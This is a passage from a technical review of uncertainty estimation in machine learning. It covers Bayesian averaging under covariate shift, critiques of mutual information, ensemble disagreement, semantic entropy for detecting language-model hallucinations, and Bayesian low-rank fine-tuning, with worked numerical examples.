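A flexible network can fail in the opposite way, when its parameter settings disagree about features that don't matter. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, used HMC to sample the posteriors of Bayesian networks. Covariate shift means that the inputs change between training and use while the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. On unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs, a 20-layer Bayesian network was over 5 percentage points more accurate than an ordinary network. On the most heavily pixelated photographs, it was 44% accurate, compared with 69% for the ordinary network.

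Their explanation is the corner pixel example on a larger scale. Many pixels near the edge of an MNIST image are blank in every training example, so the posterior over their weights is as wide as the prior. If a test image has noise in those pixels, each sampled network multiplies the noise by random weights and passes the result to its next layer.

With a single layer and two classes, this would lower confidence without changing the predicted class, because the random weights are as likely to raise the logit as to lower it by the same amount. A ReLU unit, however, outputs zero for any negative input, so decreases in its input may not offset increases. If a unit would otherwise receive zero, and the random weights add an amount with standard deviation s, its average output rises from 0 to about 0.4s. Averaging over parameter settings does not cancel this shift, and many such shifts together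 can change the predicted class.

Blank pixels are the simplest case of a general result. Izmailov and colleagues prove that if some weighted sum of the pixels has the same value in every training image, the posterior for the matching combination of first-layer weights is identical to the prior. To test this, they added noise to MNIST digits along the 50 directions in which the training images vary least. The ordinary network's accuracy hardly changed, while the Bayesian network's fell. Along the 50 directions of greatest variation, the two were about equally robust.

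On digits with altered brightness or added fog, one Bayesian convolutional network did no better than guessing, while a deep ensemble stayed above 90% accuracy. When the researchers tested MNIST-trained convolutional networks on photographs of house numbers, the Bayesian versions were almost 20 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary one. They did better on digits that were only rotated, sheared or shifted, changes that mostly preserve the linear relations between pixels.

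Deep ensembles avoid much of the problem because they average ordinary networks, whose unconstrained weights are all near zero. A less faithful approximation of the posterior was therefore more accurate in these tests. The problem arises because the posterior doesn't concentrate around the good parameter setting that ordinary training finds. Izmailov and colleagues point out that this isn't misspecification, since the model family contains that setting.

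Their main results concern accuracy, so they don't show whether mutual information rose on the images the Bayesian networks misclassified. If it did, a system that passes uncertain cases to a person could still use it. But an ordinary network that classifies the corrupted digit correctly is usually better than a Bayesian one that has to pass it to a person.

They propose a prior that gives the first layer's weights little freedom in directions where the training images don't vary:

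$$p(w) = \mathcal{N}(0,\; \alpha \Sigma + \epsilon I)$$

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the training images, α sets the overall scale, I is the identity matrix and ε is a small constant. The prior improved accuracy on most kinds of corruption, especially noise, but the Bayesian network still did worse than the ordinary one on CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast.

This remedy makes unfamiliar inputs harder to detect. Under the new prior, the corner pixel's weight has a variance of only ε. Reducing the variance from 16 to 0.0001 raises the averaged prediction for the inked image from 81.5% to 98.2%, the same as the point estimate. The higher confidence is an improvement if the ink is meaningless, but if the ink is a sign that the image isn't a digit, the lower confidence was a useful warning.

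### Conflict and ignorance

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) argue in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that mutual information is the wrong measure even when the model family and the prior are both sound. They list properties that measures of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty should have, then look for violations. One property is that epistemic uncertainty should be highest when the learner knows nothing, which they represent by a uniform belief about the probability of class 1. The table compares that belief with one that allows only two values for that probability.

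| Belief about the probability of class 1 | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything from 0 to 1, equally likely | 1.00 bit | 0.72 bits | 0.28 bits |
| Either 0 or 1, equally likely | 1.00 bit | 0 bits | 1.00 bit |

The second learner has narrowed the possibilities further, to only two probabilities, yet its mutual information is over three times as high. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses rather than ignorance.

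The figures are right, but they show a flaw only if the aim is to measure ignorance about the probability. If the aim is to measure how much of the uncertainty about the *label* comes from not knowing the probability, 0.28 bits is the correct answer for the first learner. Learning the true probability would remove only that much of its uncertainty on average, because a coin of known bias is still unpredictable. For the second learner, it would remove all of the uncertainty.

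Their other objections to mutual information are weaker. They report that moving a uniform belief from the range 0.3–0.7 to the equally wide range 0.45–0.85 raises mutual information from 0.04 to 0.08 bits. The second figure should be 0.043, so the measure does depend on location, but only slightly here. Spreading a belief more widely around the same mean always raises mutual information. Predictive entropy stays the same because it depends only on the mean, while expected entropy falls because entropy is strictly concave. They claim that mutual information can fail to rise in this case, but the two beliefs in their example have different means, 0.7 and 0.5.

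A more serious problem with using expected entropy to measure aleatoric uncertainty is that it can fall as the training set grows. The noise in the data is fixed, so an estimate of it should not depend much on the number of training examples. When Wimmer and colleagues trained deep ensembles and Laplace approximations on growing shares of MNIST and CIFAR-10, the estimate started high and fell in three of the four cases, evidently because it had included some uncertainty due to lack of data. The two methods also divided the same uncertainty differently between expected entropy and mutual information. When models trained on rectangles were shown random polygons, almost only mutual information rose with the Laplace approximation, while both measures rose with the ensemble.

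*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* explains such results by treating the two quantities as estimates. Under suitable assumptions, mutual information is the model's best estimate of how far its predictive entropy would fall with unlimited data, but that estimate can be poor. For the learner with the uniform belief, unlimited tosses would lower predictive entropy by 1 bit if the coin always lands heads and by nothing if it is fair. The mutual information of 0.28 bits is the average reduction over all the coins the learner considers possible, and may be far from the reduction for the actual coin.

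The same paper examines active-learning experiments in which mutual information chose better examples to label than predictive entropy did, even though predictive entropy tended to be closer to the long-run fall. The paper suggests this is because choosing the next example depends on how much one more label would reveal about the parameters. In its simple simulations, mutual information tracked that short-run quantity more closely. This is a good reason to keep using mutual information for data collection, but a weaker reason to use it to flag wrong predictions.

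### Error counted as noise

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, argue that an error shared by all the models often reappears as aleatoric uncertainty. This happens with the linear classifier at the dip, where its expected entropy is about 0.47 nats but the entropy of the true label noise is only 0.33.

They demonstrate the problem in regression, where each network predicts both a value and the variance of the noise around it. If a network's predicted value f̂(x) differs from the true average f(x), the variance that best fits the data is

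$$\hat{\sigma}^2(x) = \sigma^2(x) + \left(f(x) - \hat{f}(x)\right)^2$$

where σ²(x) is the true noise variance. Suppose the true average is 1.0 with a noise variance of 0.01, and every network in an ensemble predicts 0.4. Each then reports a noise variance of 0.37. The ensemble's disagreement is zero, so a user would conclude that the data are noisy and that more training would not help.

Neural networks can represent nearly any function, so Jiménez and colleagues worry less about model families that are too small than about regularisation, such as the penalty on large weights, which can push every trained network towards the same error. Their test function oscillates sharply on the left, where there is almost no noise, and is smooth on the right, where there is a lot. A deep ensemble failed to follow the oscillations, and in that region it overestimated the noise while its networks disagreed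 little. They found similar distortions with other methods and on a real dataset. This is good evidence that the problem in the linear example isn't limited to linear models, though a larger network or a weaker penalty might have fitted the oscillations.

They also argue that a deep ensemble measures only part of the variation between possible models, because its networks have different random starts but the same training data. To estimate the full variation, they trained 10 networks on each of 20 newly generated datasets. The networks' predictions varied more than those of an ordinary ensemble of 10. A Bayesian could reply that a posterior is conditional on the data collected, so it shouldn't measure variation across imaginary datasets. Neither kind of variation would reveal the linear classifier's error, since training it on 20 new datasets of 20,000 examples would produce almost the same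 horizontal line each time.

Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating estimates of epistemic uncertainty as lower bounds, and checking for bias separately with held-out data or expert knowledge. The separate check is sound advice, but an ensemble's estimate can also be too high, so it isn't always a lower bound. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* proves this for linear models with more parameters than training examples. If each weight's random starting value has standard deviation α, and the prior's standard deviation is τ, the ensemble's variance is (α/τ)² times the correct posterior variance. Doubling α therefore quadruples the ensemble's variance, even though the data haven't changed.

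### Disagreement in large models

Disagreement can also shrink because of how large models combine their parts. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) begins with a simple case. If half of all trained networks give an input a 99% probability of being class 1 and the other half give it 1%, mutual information is 0.92 bits, as before. If the networks are instead grouped at random into ensembles of 25, nearly every ensemble's average is close to 50%, and the mutual information computed from these averages is only about 0.03 bits. With ensembles of 100, it is about 0.007 bits.

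The disagreement is still there, but it is now inside the ensembles:

$$\underbrace{I_{\text{total}}}_{\text{all networks}} = \underbrace{I_{\text{between}}}_{\text{ensemble averages}} + \underbrace{I_{\text{within}}}_{\text{members of each ensemble}}$$

The total remains 0.92 bits however the networks are grouped. Kirsch suspects that a wide network acts somewhat like an ensemble, averaging over many internal parts before it produces its logits. If so, several wide networks would behave like several ensembles, and comparing their outputs would miss the disagreement inside each one.

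The evidence on actual networks is mixed. Kirsch split 24 CIFAR-10 networks into groups and used mutual information between the groups to detect photographs of house numbers. Detection slowly got worse as the groups grew from 1 network to 12, but the number of groups also fell from 24 to 2, which would have made the estimate cruder anyway. In a second experiment, ensembles of wider MNIST networks disagreed less on both digits and clothing, while their accuracy stayed about the same and they became slightly better at telling clothing from digits. Falling disagreement therefore doesn't always harm the ranking, but a developer who kept an alarm threshold chosen for narrow networks would miss many inputs with wide ones. Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), whose experiment Kirsch reproduced, however, reported much worse detection with wider networks on CIFAR-10.

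Kirsch looked for hidden disagreement by extracting 10 smaller networks from a single wide one, using trained masks that switched off different weights. Their mutual information came close to that of 10 separately trained wide networks. But the training explicitly rewarded masks for being different, so some of the disagreement may come from that training rather than from the original network. The extracted networks' predictive entropy was also worse at detecting clothing than the original network's softmax entropy. Kirsch accepts that the results are consistent with the hypothesis but do not prove it.

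Training can remove disagreement in small networks too. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) describes a problem in which a hidden coin flip decides whether inputs of an unseen kind have label 1 with probability 0.1 or 0.9. The training inputs contain no information about the flip, and the true mutual information is 0.368 nats. Networks trained across many repetitions of this problem all learn to predict 50%, the best single prediction. In an ensemble of eight, estimated mutual information fell from 0.231 nats early in training to 0.00035 at the end. The error comes from the ensemble's poor approximation of the posterior, since a faithful sample would include some networks that predict 10% and others that predict 90%, and would give the correct value.

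### The measure as relative to a model

Defenders of mutual information can accept most of these examples, because they never claimed that it detects every error. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (2022) observes that epistemic uncertainty, unlike aleatoric uncertainty, is a property of the learner and its set of hypotheses rather than of the data. Enlarging that set increases the uncertainty. On this view, the linear classifier's mutual information correctly measures the epistemic uncertainty of a learner that is certain the boundary is straight, and the remedy is to allow for curved boundaries.

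The remedy works well in the example. If the developer adds x₁² as a feature, the family includes curved boundaries, and the best fit's probability for class B at the dip rises from 18% to about 80%. The developer doesn't need to know in advance which family is right, because a prior can cover both. With 200 typical examples, the best curved boundary makes the observed labels over 100,000 times as probable as the best straight one does, so the posterior puts almost all its probability on the curved family.

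Enlarging the model family also restores some disagreement between parameter settings. A family that could fit each of the six points separately would have to learn about the dip from the 5% of examples that fall there, instead of from the whole bottom row. After 2,000 examples, its mutual information at the dip would be about 0.005 nats, ten times the linear family's. Kirsch defends mutual information as a measure of how much further data could reduce a model's predictive uncertainty, if training updates the model on new data in a roughly Bayesian way.

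The reply is weaker for unfamiliar inputs, where the data give no basis for choosing between families. Suppose the training set had contained no inputs with x₁ = 0. Then x₁² would equal 1 in every example, so a change in b could offset any change in the weight on x₁², and both families would fit equally well. At the dip, the linear family would give class A about 90% with almost no disagreement, while the larger family's predictions would vary widely. That variation would be a useful warning if the boundary dips, but if it is straight, the variation would be needless uncertainty of the kind that made Izmailov and colleagues' networks misread corrupted digits.

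Both boundaries fit the training data, so the amount of disagreement at the dip would depend on how much prior weight the developer had given to x₁². A few labelled inputs with x₁ = 0 would show which boundary is correct. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* recommends outside checks like this because a model's uncertainty alone does not reliably indicate whether to trust the model. But a developer can only run such a check on kinds of input that someone has thought to collect.

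## Whether the argument carries over to language models

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary and applies softmax, so it is a classifier with tens of thousands of classes or more. Its token probabilities are class confidences of the form p(next token | text so far, ω̂), where ω̂ is again a single setting of the parameters. The argument that softmax leaves out uncertainty about the parameters therefore applies unchanged.

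The meaning of the probabilities does change, because in the first stage of training the correct label is whichever token came next in a text, not the true answer to a question. If people often write a particular false answer, a model that predicts text perfectly will give that answer a high probability, so a model can be well calibrated on text and still be overconfident about facts.

### Several wordings for one answer

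The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and many different strings of tokens can give the same answer. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, illustrate this with three ways of saying that the capital of France is Paris. Suppose a model gives them the following probabilities, and the rest goes to one wrong answer:

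| Answer | Probability of this wording | Probability of this meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 0.40 | 0.90 (all three Paris answers) |
| "It's Paris" | 0.30 | |
| "France's capital Paris" | 0.20 | |
| "Rome" | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The most probable wording has a confidence of only 40%, although 90% of the probability is on Paris. The entropy over wordings is 1.28 nats, close to the maximum of 1.39 for four options, whereas the entropy over meanings is 0.33. If the four answers had kept their probabilities but named different cities, both entropies would be 1.28. Low confidence in a string of tokens may therefore reflect only uncertainty about how to phrase the answer, which doesn't affect whether the answer is true.

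Splitting the probability between different names for the same answer can also change which answer the model gives. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) describes a question whose answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral. The first tokens of its accepted names, "Saint", "C" and "St", had probabilities of 0.244, 0.131 and 0.115, or 0.49 in total. But "Mos", the start of a wrong answer, had 0.312, so a model that always picks the most probable token would begin with "Mos".

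Yeom and colleagues added up the probabilities of all the accepted first tokens and found that the total was fairly well calibrated, with calibration errors between 0.023 and 0.096 across seven instruction-tuned models (models trained further to follow requests). Nobody can use this total to warn of unreliable answers, since calculating it requires the correct answer. But the result suggests that the softmax output contains better information than the top token's probability alone.

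In a full sentence, most tokens are easy to predict from the ones before, so high confidence in them reveals little about the answer. Yeom and colleagues examined 500 such sentences and found that entropy peaked where the answer began. *The First Token Knows* (2026) measures confidence at that position, using the entropy of the 100 most probable candidates for the first token with any content. The measure needs only one run of the model, but it would still treat "Saint" and "St" as competing answers.

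### Confident errors on questions a model can answer

Researchers call a fluent but false or unsupported statement by a language model a hallucination. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for hallucinations that a model produces with high certainty even though it can answer the question correctly. Their procedure had three steps:

1. Find trivia and general-knowledge questions that the model answers correctly on all six attempts, five of which involve random sampling.
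2. Ask each question again after a short introduction, such as a child's request for help with a school project, and keep the questions that the model now gets wrong.
3. Measure the certainty of each wrong answer, and count it as certain if it passes a threshold chosen to separate right answers from wrong ones as well as possible.

Certainty was measured in three ways: the probability of the first answer token, the gap in probability between the two most probable tokens, and semantic entropy, which measures uncertainty over meanings. Across the Mistral models and settings in the main comparison, between 10% and 40% of hallucinations passed the threshold for certainty, and results were similar for Llama and Gemma models. About 20% of the base Mistral model's hallucinations had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, and about 20% of the instruction-tuned version's had one of at least 0.9.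 Certainty on wrong answers was as high in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model as in the 9-billion-parameter one, or slightly higher.

These percentages don't establish miscalibration, because they leave out how many correct answers were equally confident. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and 600 of the correct answers and 20 of the wrong ones have a probability above 0.9. Only about 3% of the confident answers are then wrong, while a calibrated model could be wrong on up to 10% of them.

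The recurrence of the same errors across prompts is stronger evidence of a systematic fault. Simhi and colleagues compared the high-certainty hallucinations produced under the child's introduction with those produced under a dialogue between two students. For Mistral on trivia questions, 28% of the questions in either group appeared in both, compared with 5% for same-sized random groups of hallucinations.

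It is less clear that missing parameter uncertainty explains these errors. The training data was apparently enough for the model to learn the answers, since it gave them reliably without the introduction. As with adversarial inputs, a change that shouldn't matter produces a confident mistake. Whether marginalising helps depends on whether other parameter settings that fit the same data would make the same mistakes, which Simhi and colleagues did not test.

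Yeom and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to instruction tuning. They looked at cases in which the accepted first tokens had at least 20% of the probability but the model began with a different token. In instruction-tuned Qwen models, the wrong token's probability rose from 31% with 0.8 billion parameters to 57% with 72 billion. In the base models, it stayed near 30% at every size. The models can't be nearly certain in these cases, because the selection rule leaves at most 80% of the probability for the wrong token.

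They report that 16% to 47% of hallucinations in instruction-tuned models occurred with at least 20% of the probability on the correct answer, and that this share rises with model size. This figure probably overstates how often the model had the answer available. In about four-fifths of these cases, the model began with an accepted token and then went wrong, as with "Adam Levine" in place of "Adam Smith". The probability on "Adam" could have come from "Adam Levine" all along. The remaining cases, in which the first token was already wrong, made up only 2.9% to 10.2% of all hallucinations.

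*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) gives examples of much more confident errors, with probabilities of at least 0.97, in eight fields of knowledge. On a question about Waterloo, an instruction-tuned model answered "France" with a confidence of 0.989, when the correct answer was Belgium. The correct token ranked second in an earlier layer but fell to 18th in the final layers. Since these are selected cases, they don't show how common such errors are.

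Evidence on the larger commercial models is less direct. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V3.2, but it used their self-reported confidence, which is text the models write and may differ from their softmax probabilities. Wrong answers usually came with lower confidence than correct ones, but the confidence was often still high. In one DeepSeek setting, average confidence was nearly the same for wrong and correct answers.

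### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy addresses the problem of wording by measuring uncertainty over meanings. Farquhar and colleagues calculate it as follows:

1. Sample several answers to the question, ten in their main experiments, from one model, changing only the random seed.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, which a second language model judges.
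3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group and rescale the totals so that they sum to one.
4. Calculate the entropy of these totals.

With P(c | x) as the total probability of meaning c for question x, the quantity being estimated is

$$SE(x) = -\sum_c P(c \mid x) \log P(c \mid x), \qquad P(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} P(s \mid x)$$

where s runs over the answers with that meaning. If the token probabilities aren't available, the share of samples in each group can replace P(c | x). Nine answers that mean Paris and one that means Rome give an entropy of 0.33, as in the table.

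The method targets what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. When they asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the incorrect G12D. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 79.0%, compared with 69.1% for entropy over wordings. However, the method can flag a correct answer when it groups answers badly, as in one example where it separated answers with an exact date from an answer with only the year.

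A single model's samples can reveal missing knowledge because most factual questions have only one right answer. Such questions involve little aleatoric uncertainty about meaning, so if the samples spread over several meanings, the model probably did not learn the answer in training. Pearce and colleagues argue similarly that one image classifier's softmax output already reflects some epistemic uncertainty. The inference fails for a request such as "Name a French city", where many answers are correct and high semantic entropy does not indicate missing knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues say that their analysis does not distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty.

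Sampling many answers from a language model estimates the entropy of p(c | x, ω̂), because every sample comes from the same parameters. More samples make that estimate more precise, but they don't marginalise over the parameters, which would require answers from different parameter settings.

Suppose a model answers "Sydney" 99% of the time when asked for the capital of Australia, and "Canberra" otherwise. Its semantic entropy is 0.06 nats, and sampling more answers doesn't change that. If 40% of the posterior's parameter settings instead gave "Canberra" 99% of the time, the averaged prediction would give Sydney about 60% and have an entropy of 0.67 nats, of which 0.62 would be mutual information. If every setting favoured Sydney, averaging would not help either, because the averaged prediction would still favour Sydney.

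Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this weakness in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They called an error self-consistent if 15 random samples all had the same meaning as the model's main, wrong answer. Across four models and two question sets, semantic entropy detected these errors with AUROCs of 36% to 54%, compared with 82% to 92% for other errors. The definition almost guarantees these low scores, since samples that all share one meaning have an entropy of zero, which can at best tie with the entropy for a correct answer. But token probabilities also did poorly, with AUROCs of 46% to 63%. In larger Qwen and Llama models, other errors were much rarer, while self-consistent errors were about as frequent or slightly more frequent.

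Different models often make different self-consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently repeated the same wrong answer on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made such an error. Comparing the two models would therefore expose many errors that resampling one of them misses. This comparison wouldn't marginalise over one model's posterior, because the two have different designs and training data. The Llama model is also five times as large and may simply answer more of the questions correctly.

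Tan and colleagues trained a detector on the internal activations of both the original model and a second model. For Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors on science questions, adding a 3-billion-parameter Llama model raised the AUROC from 82.5% to 84.5%. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model raised it to 87.9%, so part of the benefit probably comes from the second model's greater knowledge.

### Averaging over fine-tuning weights

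Training many large language models to sample a posterior would be extremely expensive, so researchers have mostly turned to fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to a task with a smaller dataset. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) makes this cheap by freezing the original weights W₀ and adding two small trainable matrices to selected layers. For a layer with input a, the output becomes

$$h = W_0 a + BAa$$

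*BaLoRA* (2026), a Bayesian version of LoRA, explains that B usually starts at zero so that the model's behaviour is initially unchanged. If W₀ is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and the adapter has rank 8, A and B together have 65,536 entries, compared with nearly 17 million in W₀.

Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, introduced Laplace-LoRA, which applies the Laplace approximation to a finished set of adapters. It fits a bell curve around the trained values of A and B, then uses a linear approximation of the network to turn that into a bell curve over the logits:

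$$f(x) \sim \mathcal{N}\left(f_{\hat{\theta}}(x),\; J_x \Sigma J_x^{T}\right)$$

Here θ̂ stands for the trained adapter weights, Σ for their covariance, and J_x for how much each logit changes with each weight on input x. The method samples logits from this distribution, applies softmax to each sample and averages the probabilities. For LLaMA2-7B, it averages over about 6 million adapter weights and keeps the original 7 billion fixed.

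The resulting uncertainty is about what the fine-tuning data don't determine, given W₀. A question unlike those data may receive a wide spread of logits, as the image with the inked corner did, even if the model learned the answer in its original training. If W₀ encodes an error that the adapters hardly affect, every sampled setting of the adapters will reproduce it. Disagreement between samples may also be hard to see in large networks if, as Kirsch suspects, they already average over many internal parts.

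Yang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B on small sets of multiple-choice and true/false questions. Each option corresponds to one token, which avoids the problem of wording. The table gives calibration errors on four of their six datasets.

| Method | Winogrande-small | ARC-Easy | OpenBookQA | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 31.2% | 13.4% | 16.1% | 4.0% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 29.4% | 12.4% | 15.0% | 4.1% |
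| Ensemble of three sets of adapters | 24.7% | 9.9% | 13.3% | 3.5% |
| Laplace, output layer only | 22.8% | 11.6% | 15.8% | 4.0% |
| Laplace, all adapters | 2.1% | 5.4% | 6.4% | 2.1% |

Laplace-LoRA greatly reduced overconfidence with almost no change in accuracy, and it increased memory use by only about 1% to 5%. On Winogrande-small, where each question has two options, ordinary fine-tuning gave an average cross-entropy loss of 3.15, although 67.4% of the model's answers were correct. Assigning each option a probability of 50% would have given a much lower loss of 0.69. Laplace-LoRA reduced the loss to 0.60. The ensemble helped less, and it did not capture any uncertainty about the original weights because its three members shared them.

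Most of this improvement does not require a posterior. In a separate comparison, Yang and colleagues held back some training examples to tune temperature scaling. Laplace-LoRA had a lower calibration error than temperature scaling on five of the six datasets, but a higher one on ARC-Challenge (7.5% compared with 4.6%). Its cross-entropy loss was lower on all six, by at most 0.05. On familiar questions, the main problem was evidently general overconfidence.

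A posterior should help more when the questions change. Yang and colleagues took models fine-tuned on OpenBookQA and tested them on four academic subjects:

| Subject | Ordinary fine-tuning | Ensemble | Laplace, all adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 34.2% | 30.4% | 15.8% |
| Engineering | 38.4% | 31.7% | 25.5% |
| Law | 35.2% | 32.7% | 24.7% |
| Health | 34.2% | 31.0% | 17.9% |

These calibration errors are much lower with Laplace-LoRA but still large. They also don't measure how well a method detects unfamiliar questions, because a method can improve calibration by lowering confidence on every question. If all the calibration error is overconfidence, average confidence equals accuracy plus calibration error. By this rough estimate, Laplace-LoRA lowered confidence by about 10 points on OpenBookQA and 14 points on the four subjects. The larger drop on the four subjects suggests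 that it separates familiar from unfamiliar questions slightly better than ordinary fine-tuning, but calculating an AUROC would require the confidence of each answer.

Later methods learn the distribution during fine-tuning rather than afterwards. *BLoB* (2024), for example, uses variational inference. According to *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models* (2024), BLoB gives each entry of A an independent bell curve and each entry of B a single value. For a given input to a layer with a rank-8 adapter, the outputs from different samples can then differ in at most 8 of the layer's 4,096 output directions. The samples therefore miss many ways in which the full model could be wrong.

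The method in *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) also learns its distribution during fine-tuning, and the paper compares it with Laplace-LoRA on the same kinds of shift. Laplace-LoRA had the lowest calibration error on familiar questions and small shifts. The *Bayesian-LoRA* method had the lowest error on computer science, law and health, but Laplace-LoRA kept its advantage on engineering. The paper's explanation is that methods applied after training learn a fixed rescaling that becomes outdated when the questions change. This describes temperature scaling well but Laplace-LoRA less well, because Laplace-LoRA's correction varies with the input and only the strength of its prior is fixed. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026) extends such comparisons to models that handle images as well as text.
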